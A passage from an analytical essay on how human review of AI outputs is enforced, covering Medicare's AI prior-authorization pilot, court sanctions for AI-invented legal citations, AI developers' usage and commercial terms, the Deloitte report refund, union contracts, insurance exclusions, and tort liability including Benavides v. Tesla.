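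Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the companies' pay depends on requests that do not result in a paid claim. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The risk of losing payment is a weak safeguard if few patients appeal. Suppose a company earns $200 per denial and wrongly denies 100 patients. If 12 appeal, matching the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, and all win, the company loses $2,400 and keeps $17,600. The clinician's review therefore has to catch most of the errors, but the clinician works for the company that profits from denials.

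Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies in the pilot about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials that it questioned. In June, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients described the pilot as "horrendous" and full of red tape. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending it, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

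The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the government's records and published about 1,000 pages of them in September. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. The group criticises the programme, and complaints can't establish how often patients were harmed. But the agency's own letters support the group's account of backlogs and questionable denials.

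The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October and covered the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the pilot states and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%, while use of services outside the pilot showed no significant change. The data included patients who weren't on Medicare, so the fall among patients subject to WISeR may have been larger.

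Experts consider the targeted services low-value for most patients, so much of that decline may be welcome. But usage could have fallen because clinicians carefully rejected unnecessary injections, because requests sat in a backlog, or because doctors gave up asking. To find out how much each contributed, CMS would need to know how many requests doctors made, how long the answers took and what the clinicians read before they refused.

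## Lawyers' personal responsibility for what they file

A lawyer who files an unchecked brief takes a more obvious risk than an insurer's doctor who signs a denial without opening the file. The doctor's failure is hidden, and few patients appeal. The brief goes on the court's record, where the other side has a strong reason to attack it, and a judge can punish the lawyer who signed it. If the threat of personal sanctions makes people check AI outputs anywhere, it should do so here, especially for invented citations, which anyone with a legal database can look up.

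### What a lawyer certifies

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper filed in a civil case. By presenting it to the court, the lawyer certifies, based on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper has no improper purpose, such as delay, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be after investigation. People who represent themselves certify the same things.

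A lawyer who cites a decision that doesn't exist can hardly have made the reasonable inquiry the rule requires, even though the rule doesn't mention AI or require lawyers to read every case in the brief. An honest belief that the software was right is generally no defence, although some courts require proof of bad faith if the judge raises the matter unprompted. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

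The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies older professional duties to generative AI. Competence means understanding a tool's limits well enough to know how much checking its output needs. Supervision means that a firm's managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI and see that staff follow them. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, points out that the opinion sets no fixed amount of checking, because the right amount varies with the tool and the job. The opinion is only advisory, and each state disciplines lawyers under its own rules.

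The English High Court took a similar line in June 2025 in *Ayinde*, a judgment on two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent decisions in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if a trainee had done the work. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that in future it would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had fulfilled their responsibilities.

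### From a $5,000 fine to a six-month suspension

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research and a colleague signed the brief, which cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the two colleagues submitted "copies" also written by ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

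Two years later a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, decided that fines were not enough. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, one lawyer had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and neither the colleague who signed them nor the head of their practice group had checked the citations. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, courts would not have so many earlier cases to cite. She did not sanction the firm, which had taken reasonable precautions.

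The penalty in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* reached $110,204, the largest that Vaquill AI found in October 2026 for any US case involving a lawyer. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

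Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among US lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, which is less than the fine in *Mata*. Fines have also become rarer as a share of recorded cases, according to figures in Langham's 2026 article for the Maryland bar association, *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. US courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases (19%) in 2025, but in only 58 of 668 (9%) in 2026 up to late July. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine, but Langham's phrase "ongoing crackdown" fits the worst cases better than the ordinary ones.

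Judges also punish lawyers more for covering up an error than for failing to check for it. After reviewing 100 cases, Feldman (2026) concluded in *After the Hallucination* that candour, delay and blame-shifting often determine how severe the consequences are. The Ninth Circuit said that the lawyers in *Lnu* might have received lesser sanctions if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the brief. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit errors quickly than to check before filing, since a lawyer who apologises at once may be punished lightly.

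### What 2,334 cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 206 cases in July 2025, when MPR News (2025) carried an interview with him, and 1,455 in May 2026, according to its web page, *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 cases on 23 November.

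When Vaquill AI counted the 1,492 US cases in October, most involved people representing themselves (885) rather than lawyers (587). The lawyers' cases had risen from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

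The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. A case enters it only if somebody spots the problem and a judge writes about it. The total depends partly on how well users check AI output, but also on how many people use AI, how often it produces invented material, and how often someone else catches what users miss.

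In a hypothetical example, lawyers file 10,000 briefs drafted with AI. The tools put fake citations in 10% of the drafts, lawyers fail to catch 40% of those drafts, and half of the bad briefs filed lead to a written decision. The result is 200 recorded cases. Then AI use doubles, better tools cut the share of bad drafts to 4%, and the share of bad briefs that lead to a written decision rises to 60%. The number of recorded cases falls to 192, although lawyers still miss 40% of the bad drafts.

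Something like this may be happening. Robert reports that the database logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Late additions will probably raise the recent figures, but the fall looks real. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models and tools, not to more careful lawyers. Meanwhile, AI use has kept rising. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates reported using AI on the job in 2026, up from 80% in 2025.

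People without lawyers offer a rough comparison, because courts can fine them but they have no licence to lose. One had to pay more than $66,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. If harsher sanctions had made lawyers much more careful, we would expect lawyers' share of the cases to shrink. By Langham's figures, it was 40% in the US in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026. This is weak evidence, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public, but it gives little sign that the sanctions have worked.

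### Why lawyers still don't look

Lawyers' own explanations are unreliable because they usually give them while trying to reduce a penalty.

Lawyers who don't check their filings may think that nobody will notice. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, calculates that there is about one documented US case of AI hallucination for every 41,000 lawsuits filed since 2023. That ratio may explain why the danger feels remote, although it isn't the chance of being caught, since most of those lawsuits contained no invented citations. A lawyer who expected to be caught less than one time in ten might risk a $3,000 fine to save $300 worth of checking, but probably wouldn't risk a suspension.

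Detection is getting easier, however. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. Judges have also begun to admonish lawyers who fail to spot an opponent's fakes, according to an *ABA Journal* article that Currier (2026) quotes. But the risk of detection does not deter every lawyer. In the New York case *LeTennier*, counsel cited many of the fake decisions after learning of the problem, then told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fakes.

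Misplaced trust, which can come from automation bias or the supplier's reputation, explains more. In *Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product sold to lawyers by the owner of the Westlaw legal database. The court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted companies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools are probably better, but when errors are rare, lawyers may stop checking for them. A tool that invents one citation in 200 will produce, on average, one fake in every ten briefs of twenty citations.

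Some lawyers may not think of themselves as using AI. According to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, and the *Guardian* understood that it had come from an AI answer in an internet search. A firm's ban on chatbots would not have covered that search.

Deadlines are a poor excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist, because looking up thirty citations at a minute each takes half an hour. Lack of time is a better explanation for not reading all thirty decisions. It can also prevent a second reviewer from checking a brief properly. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over AI-generated authorities but fined only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received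 the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him or her a fine was reasonable, but it gives local counsel less reason to insist on an earlier draft.

Delegation seems to matter most in the cases described here. The lawyers who signed in *Mata* and *Johnson* trusted a colleague's research, and the solicitor in *Ayinde* trusted his client's. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, a New Mexico immigration case described by Thomson Reuters, the plaintiff's lawyer had hired a freelance attorney, and the court sanctioned the lawyer who filed the brief. Each extra person makes it easier to assume that someone else has checked. Holding the signatory responsible is sensible because it makes clear who must do the final check, but it works only if the signatory knows this before filing the brief.

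### California's "personally verified"

California's SB 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars any court filing from containing a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, lawyers who use generative AI must also take reasonable steps to verify its output, correct errors, and disclose the use to the court for every document they submit. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in 2026.

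The bill became slightly weaker as it was amended. In May it required the responsible attorney to "personally read and verify" the citations, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The final version lets any one of the responsible attorneys verify them and doesn't mention reading. A lawyer who confirms that a case exists without opening it could argue that they have verified the citation.

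The ban is part of California's counterpart to Rule 11, which lets a lawyer avoid a sanction by withdrawing or correcting the paper within 21 days, even if the judge found the fake. Federal Rule 11 allows those 21 days only when the other side asks for sanctions. A California lawyer who skips the check can therefore wait to see whether anyone notices, though the state bar could still act on the separate duty to verify. The ban also refers only to attorneys, so it does little about people who represent themselves.

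Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one. Clio argues that lawyers need to follow the existing rules and that the profession doesn't need new ones. Clio is right that the duty already exists, because a lawyer who cites a fake case breaks Rule 11. But a specific rule still helps the judge, who no longer has to decide what a reasonable inquiry would have been.

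### Looking up a case and judging it

A citation is among the easiest outputs to check, because a lookup tool can show whether the case exists without any legal expertise. Hicks distinguishes citing a nonexistent case from three mistakes that take more work to find: citing a real case for something it doesn't say, relying on a decision that a later court has overturned, and making a weak argument. A lawyer can catch a misdescribed case by reading it, and an overturned one by using a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision. Only someone who knows the client and the law can catch a weak argument.

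A lawyer might need half an hour to confirm that thirty citations exist, and ten hours to read them at twenty minutes each. Even then, the lawyer has checked only what is in the brief, which won't show whether the AI left out a better precedent. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

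Some lawyers have removed fake cases or quotations from a brief without correcting the legal claims that went with them. In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, and the court called it a cover-up. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, decided in November 2026, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in place. After these edits, both briefs might have passed an automatic search for fake citations or quotations.

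Sanctions will probably become less effective as AI tools improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to prove. A judge can quickly confirm that a cited case doesn't exist. But a brief that cites only real cases and misses one that would have won the dispute doesn't breach Rule 11 as long as its arguments aren't frivolous. The court won't fine the lawyer, and the client may never learn about the missed case.

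## What contracts and insurance policies demand

Lawyers have a duty to the court to check every filing, regardless of the AI company's terms of service. A software company or a consultant may have no such legal duty, so a contract may be the only thing that requires anyone to check an output. These contracts usually form a chain. For example, a software vendor might build a loan-assessment tool on a general-purpose model from Anthropic or OpenAI and sell it to a bank. The vendor accepts the model developer's terms, the bank accepts the vendor's, and the loan applicant receives the decision. In each contract, the seller tends to pass the buyer the duty to review outputs and most of the liability for failing to do so.

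### What the model developers require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, lists eleven high-risk areas, including credit, insurance, housing, employment and medicine. In each, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the deployer must tell the affected person that AI was involved.

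A bank using Anthropic's models would have to review loan approvals as well as refusals. Anthropic waives review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for loans. Excluding loans is defensible because a loan that someone can't repay also does harm. The waiver suits health insurers because they can automate full payments and have their doctors review denials, but they still need a reviewer when they pay only part of a claim.

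Like Colorado's law, the policy exempts preparatory work, meaning internal drafting, research or summarising that is not the final recommendation. If the vendor's tool only summarises each applicant's finances on one page and the bank's employee decides, nobody has to check the page against the bank statements.

Anthropic has changed who must comply with its review requirement. Its post on the 2025 version, *Usage policy update*, limited the requirement to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current text covers anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation, so the vendor must comply even if it sells only to banks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list. The news site with eighty council reports a week therefore no longer breaks this rule if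 no editor reads them, though the EU AI Act would require it to label them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's. A November 2025 copy of the policies referred to high-stakes "decisions" instead. The new wording expressly includes transactions and submissions. This matters for AI agents, which may file a benefits claim, for example, without deciding anything.

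OpenAI doesn't define human review or say who is qualified to do it. An employee who clicks through four hundred loan files in an afternoon has arguably reviewed them in OpenAI's sense, but hardly in Anthropic's. Neither company sets a minimum review time.

A separate OpenAI rule bars anyone from building or offering a tool that gives others advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The earlier wording, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, prohibited the "provision" of tailored advice and didn't mention building tools. The new wording clearly allows a tenant to ask ChatGPT about her own lease, but bars a company from selling a lease-advice chatbot with no lawyer involved. "Appropriate involvement" could mean that a lawyer reads every answer or only that a lawyer once approved the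 chatbot's design.

Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bars automated decisions made without human supervision in high-risk fields if they materially harm people's rights. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services required appropriate human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for people. "Supervision" and "oversight" are looser terms than "review" and might describe an employee who watches a dashboard.

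Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses of its models even with human review, including making or suggesting decisions in criminal justice, such as those on sentencing and early release. The Virginia judge who must be "involved" in a decision therefore couldn't get the recommendation from Claude unless Anthropic had agreed different terms with the state, as it sometimes does with government customers.

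### Outputs sold "as is"

Usage policies single out sensitive uses. The commercial terms cover everything else a customer might do with an output, down to a product description.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial terms*, the customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". It must also warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. These terms are older than the usage policy, and were still dated 17 June 2025 when ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms* captured them on 21 October 2026.

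OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) also told customers to evaluate outputs by "utilizing human review as appropriate". By May 2025 OpenAI had dropped those words from the equivalent clause, which made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs were accurate and appropriate. The change probably makes little practical difference, because the customer bears the whole risk and can choose to check outputs with people, with software or not at all. A further revision took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), but the details below describe the May 2025 version.

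In that version, OpenAI promised that its services would broadly work as documented, but otherwise supplied them "as is", with no promise that content would be accurate. It capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Suppose the vendor pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a run of bad outputs. If it proved a breach of contract, it would normally recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. Proving a breach would be hard, because an inaccurate answer may not breach a contract that doesn't promise accuracy.

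The developers have a reasonable case for these terms. OpenAI can't tell whether a paragraph will end up in a birthday card or a loan refusal, and it couldn't charge a few cents for an answer if it had to insure every use. A bank using the model to assess loans has the applicant's file and knows what harm an error could do. But it can't retrain the model or find out why it misread a payslip, so it can only keep catching recurring errors.

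OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add duties for particular products. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should "always verify" its information and must not rely primarily or solely on it for a decision about a patient. They may not use the product to analyse medical images or signals. These limits follow the conditions of the FDA's exemption for clinical decision software so closely that the match is probably deliberate.

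The same document makes customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf. It requires customers to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agents' actions and communications. An office manager whose agent sends two hundred emails a day has therefore agreed to supervise them, whether or not the manager has time to do so.

Vendors pass such duties on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* shows the same clause in three software agreements. In it, customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms and acknowledge that factual statements need independent checking. Public bodies can take on the duty too, because Anthropic offers its terms with the same clause through Carahsoft, which resells to government.

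A large bank can ask the vendor to promise that it has tested the tool or to accept a higher cap on its liability, while a small credit union will mostly get the vendor's standard form. Gunderson Dettmer's *2026 AI Laws Update* says state AI laws are already shaping vendors' contracts through AI addenda and clauses that divide the risk, even though most start-ups are too small for the laws to cover them directly. The law also sets some limits on what the parties can agree to. Colorado, for example, bans certain indemnities for discrimination.

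### When nobody does the review

A customer that skips a required review breaks its contract, and both model developers can then suspend or end its access. Anthropic's policy also mentions warnings and slower service. If a vendor's tool runs on one model and the developer cuts off the vendor's access, every bank that uses the tool loses it on the same day, including the banks that reviewed properly.

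The breach may also increase what the customer owes. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement normally protected customers from claims for indirect losses, but not if they had broken its restrictions on use, which required them to follow the usage policies. A vendor that automated refusals without human review would have lost that protection, so OpenAI could have claimed its own lost profits, up to the general cap. The customer also had to cover, without any cap, third parties' claims against OpenAI arising from the customer's application or content, whether or not a person had reviewed the outputs.

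The developer can use these powers only if it learns that a review was skipped, which is hard to detect from outside. Anthropic may be able to see from its servers that a vendor submits 10,000 loan files a month, but not how long the bank's employee spent reviewing each one. Anthropic can ask, because its commercial terms oblige customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use. But the answer could force Anthropic to give up that customer's revenue.

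Neither company's policy includes an example of a customer losing access for failing to review outputs, or a figure for how often this happens. The misuse that prompted changes in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) was of other kinds, including influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. A prompt can reveal that a user wants to run a network of fake news sites, but a request to assess a loan applicant looks the same whether or not someone reviews the output.

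The clauses may matter more after something has gone wrong. If a refused applicant sues, her lawyer can show the court that the bank had accepted terms that required it to check outputs, so the bank will struggle to argue that it didn't know they could be wrong. The applicant usually can't enforce the developer's policy because she isn't a party to it, but a claim based on the bank's own promises might be more likely to succeed. The claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth survived in part because the insurers had stated in their documents that clinicians would decide.

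### How editing can cost a customer its indemnity

Developers do accept one risk of using outputs, copyright infringement. If a business customer publishes an output and is sued for infringement, OpenAI promises to cover the claim, and the May 2025 agreement set no cap on this coverage. The promise doesn't extend to a wrongly refused loan, a defamatory sentence or a misdiagnosis.

OpenAI's indemnity also has conditions, and several concern what a reviewer does. Under the current service terms, the customer loses the indemnity if it knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or if it disabled or ignored OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features. These conditions encourage checking. If a marketing employee publishes a brochure despite a warning that a passage matches a published guide, the employer can't expect OpenAI to pay.

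Another condition works against review. OpenAI's indemnity does not apply where the output "was modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Suppose the employee reads the brochure, corrects an interest rate and rewrites a clumsy paragraph. If a competitor later sues over a paragraph the employee didn't change, OpenAI could still argue that the edits cost the customer its cover. OpenAI couldn't make that argument if the employee had published the text unread.

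A court might reject such a broad reading of the clause, and OpenAI might never argue for it. But the drafting seems careless about whether a modification caused the claim. In the May 2025 agreement, the indemnity for the service itself excluded claims only "to the extent arising from" a modification, and the clause on outputs has no such limit. A cautious customer would keep the original output with the edited version, so it could at least show where the disputed words came from.

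When Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to customers who build on OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, it required them to put specified safeguards in place, including content filters and testing. Such conditions are more useful because an outsider can much more easily verify afterwards whether a filter was on than whether an employee was paying attention.

A reviewer of AI-generated code also has to check for licence restrictions. OpenAI warns that generated code may be subject to other people's licences, including open-source ones. A programmer can confirm that a function works and still miss a licence that restricts how the company may distribute the product.

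### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded the Australian government part of the fee for a report that contained AI errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the report came out, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

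Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed in the new version that the team had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reference list shrank from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The tool ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud under the department's own licence, so the department was both Microsoft's customer and Deloitte's client. Under terms like those described above, the customer had to evaluate the outputs. But the department had hired Deloitte to produce a reliable report, and could fairly assume that Deloitte had checked its own footnotes. A reader who was not party to any of these contracts found the errors.

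Lack of time is a poor excuse here, as it is for lawyers' fake citations. Looking up all 141 references at A$300 an hour would have cost about A$700, or 0.16% of the fee.

A refund compensates the client for work it didn't get, but it does little to deter the next failure if most clients never check for errors. A consultancy that refunds a quarter of its fee on one report in fifty gives up half a percent of its revenue. The publicity surely hurt Deloitte more than repaying the instalment did.

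A client that wants more than a refund can specify the review in the contract. It can require the supplier to disclose AI use before starting, name the person who will check the work, and keep a record of what that person checked. Disclosure is the most valuable of these for a client with its own experts, because the experts then know where to look. A clause that merely requires "human review of all AI-generated content" would have added little in Deloitte's case, since Deloitte's staff had presumably read the report before sending it.

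### Unions and the people who can see the review

Collective agreements make it easier than most commercial contracts do to tell whether a review took place, because the people they protect share a workplace with the reviewer. A bank employee's colleagues know whether she opened the file, while the developer doesn't. Their union can also file a grievance, which an arbitrator can decide.

The UC Berkeley Labor Center keeps an inventory of technology clauses in American union contracts. Relatively few such clauses mention AI by name, and some of the most useful predate the current systems. Under the Teamsters' national agreement with the delivery company UPS, for instance, the company may not dismiss a driver solely on information from GPS or a successor system unless the case involves dishonesty. It must otherwise confirm the violation by direct observation or other corroborating evidence.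 That rule is stricter than California's SB 947, which lets a manager corroborate a score with the data that produced it.

The journalists' union at the news organisation Politico took a dispute over AI to arbitration. Its contract required sixty days' notice of certain new technology and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico had published AI-generated live summaries of political events in 2024, and later offered subscribers a tool that produced policy reports. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both had breached the agreement. The model developers' policies lack this kind of enforcement. The journalists had seen the unedited summaries published under their employer's name, knew their own editing standards, and had a strong interest in complaining.

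A union bargains for its members, though, so readers or loan applicants benefit only when their interests match those of the members. Bank employees might well trade a review clause for higher pay.

### Insurance that ignores the reviewer

A deployer that can't pass a loss to its vendor may turn to its insurer. Ordinary liability policies have often not mentioned AI, which left room to argue that they covered it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard exclusions from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for much of the industry. These apply to general liability insurance, which covers things such as bodily injury, property damage and defamation. The broadest exclusion removes cover for all of these if the harm arises out of generative AI. A narrower one removes it only for defamation and similar injuries. Each insurer decides whether to add them to a policy.

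These exclusions depend on which technology caused the harm, regardless of how carefully anyone checked its output. Suppose a restaurant chain publishes an AI-written allergen guide and a customer falls ill. Under the broad exclusion, the insurer can refuse the claim whether a dietitian spent a day checking the guide or nobody read it. The exclusion still gives the chain more reason to hire a dietitian, because the chain will have to pay for such mistakes itself.

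The bank's position is less clear. The exclusions define generative AI as a system that can create content or responses, which may not cover a conventional credit-scoring model but almost certainly covers the loan tool built on a language model.

The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and professional firms. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, to inadequate AI procedures or training, and to failing to notice that somebody else's material came from an AI. A consultancy with this exclusion in its policy would have no cover for the failure that embarrassed Deloitte.

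Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy pays out when a system performs much worse than it did at the outset. If the bank's tool assessed 95% of 10,000 files correctly when the policy began and later only 85%, errors would have risen from 500 to 1,500, and the bank might have a claim. It would probably have no claim if the tool had made 1,500 errors from the start.

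None of these exclusions or triggers depends on whether a person reviewed the output. But the application form can make review a condition of cover. An insurer may ask whether a qualified employee checks AI outputs before they reach customers. If a bank answers yes and a claim later reveals nine-second approvals, the insurer may be able to reduce the payment or cancel the policy on the grounds that the answer was misleading. Few other parties to these contracts have as much reason to check the bank's logs, but the insurer will normally do so only when it has a large claim to resist.

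It is hard to tell whether careful deployers pay lower premiums, because insurers rarely publish how they price risk. A fire insurer can charge less for a building with sprinklers because an inspector can see them and decades of claims show how much damage they prevent. A similar discount for human review is harder to offer, because the insurer would need to know how many errors the reviewer catches.

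## Who is liable when a reviewed output causes harm

Contracts and insurance policies divide losses among the companies that agreed to them. The victim of a bad output usually hasn't signed anything, so a court has to decide whether the reviewer, the reviewer's employer or the developer must pay.

Suppose a hospital uses software that proposes drug doses. A five-year-old weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms), but the software reads the 44 as kilograms and proposes more than twice the right dose. A pharmacist approves the dose, and the child suffers kidney damage that costs the family $500,000.

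### What the family has to prove

To win against the pharmacist, the family must prove negligence. She clearly owed the child a duty of care. Whether she breached it depends largely on what she could see. If the screen showed the child's age beside the weight, a careful pharmacist should have noticed that 44 kilograms was an unlikely weight for a five-year-old. If it showed only the dose and a green tick, many competent pharmacists would also have approved it, which is good evidence that she wasn't careless.

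The family must also prove that her carelessness caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented it. If a careful check catches such errors 40% of the time, the family recovers nothing from her, even if she never looked at the order. At 60%, she owes the full $500,000. French courts can instead compensate for a lost chance, which would give the family $200,000 in the 40% case. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the less reliable human review is, the harder it becomes to hold anyone liable for skipping it.

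As the pharmacist's employer, the hospital is liable for her negligence at work, so the family's easiest way to get compensation from it may be to prove that she was careless.

If the reviewer wasn't careless, the family can argue that the hospital was, for example because it gave her 600 orders to review in one shift. Suppose an extra minute per order costs $1, one order in 20,000 contains an error that would cause $500,000 of harm, and the extra minute would catch half of those errors. The extra minute would then prevent an average of $12.50 of harm per order, which is more than it costs, so the hospital was negligent under the Learned Hand formula. But the family would still have to show that the extra minute would probably have saved this child, and a 50% chance isn't enough.

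The family can sue the developer for careless design or testing, or under strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. Florida courts, for example, ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An alternative is easy to find here, because the software could have blocked any dose based on a weight that didn't fit the child's age. A bigger obstacle is that American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that people harmed by unsafe AI products have very few legal options.

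The developer will probably blame the pharmacist, whose job was to catch such errors. A later act can break the causal link between a defect and the harm, but generally only if the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen that act. If the pharmacist had typed in a different dose, ten times too high, the software's mistake would not have caused the injury. If she had dismissed a flashing alert about the child's weight because she wanted to go home, the developer would have a decent argument. But if she approved the dose as the 412th order of her shift, she made a mistake that a developer should expect from a tired person. Her approval might then reduce the developer's share of the loss without removing it.

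American drug makers can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. The developer might similarly argue that it warned the pharmacist to check every weight. That would help against a claim about missing warnings, but it wouldn't excuse a bad design. The warning also suggests that the developer knew reviewers might not check.

### How a jury divided the blame for a crash

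A Florida jury weighed similar arguments in *Benavides v. Tesla*, although the human in that case was supervising a car. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the system's 45 mph limit. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

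The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but it neither braked nor warned the driver. It hit the SUV, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee admitted he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the case go to trial, because an injury can have several causes and there was evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road.

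The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months McGee had owned it. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had a record of these lapses but still relied on him to supervise the system, and it neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use.

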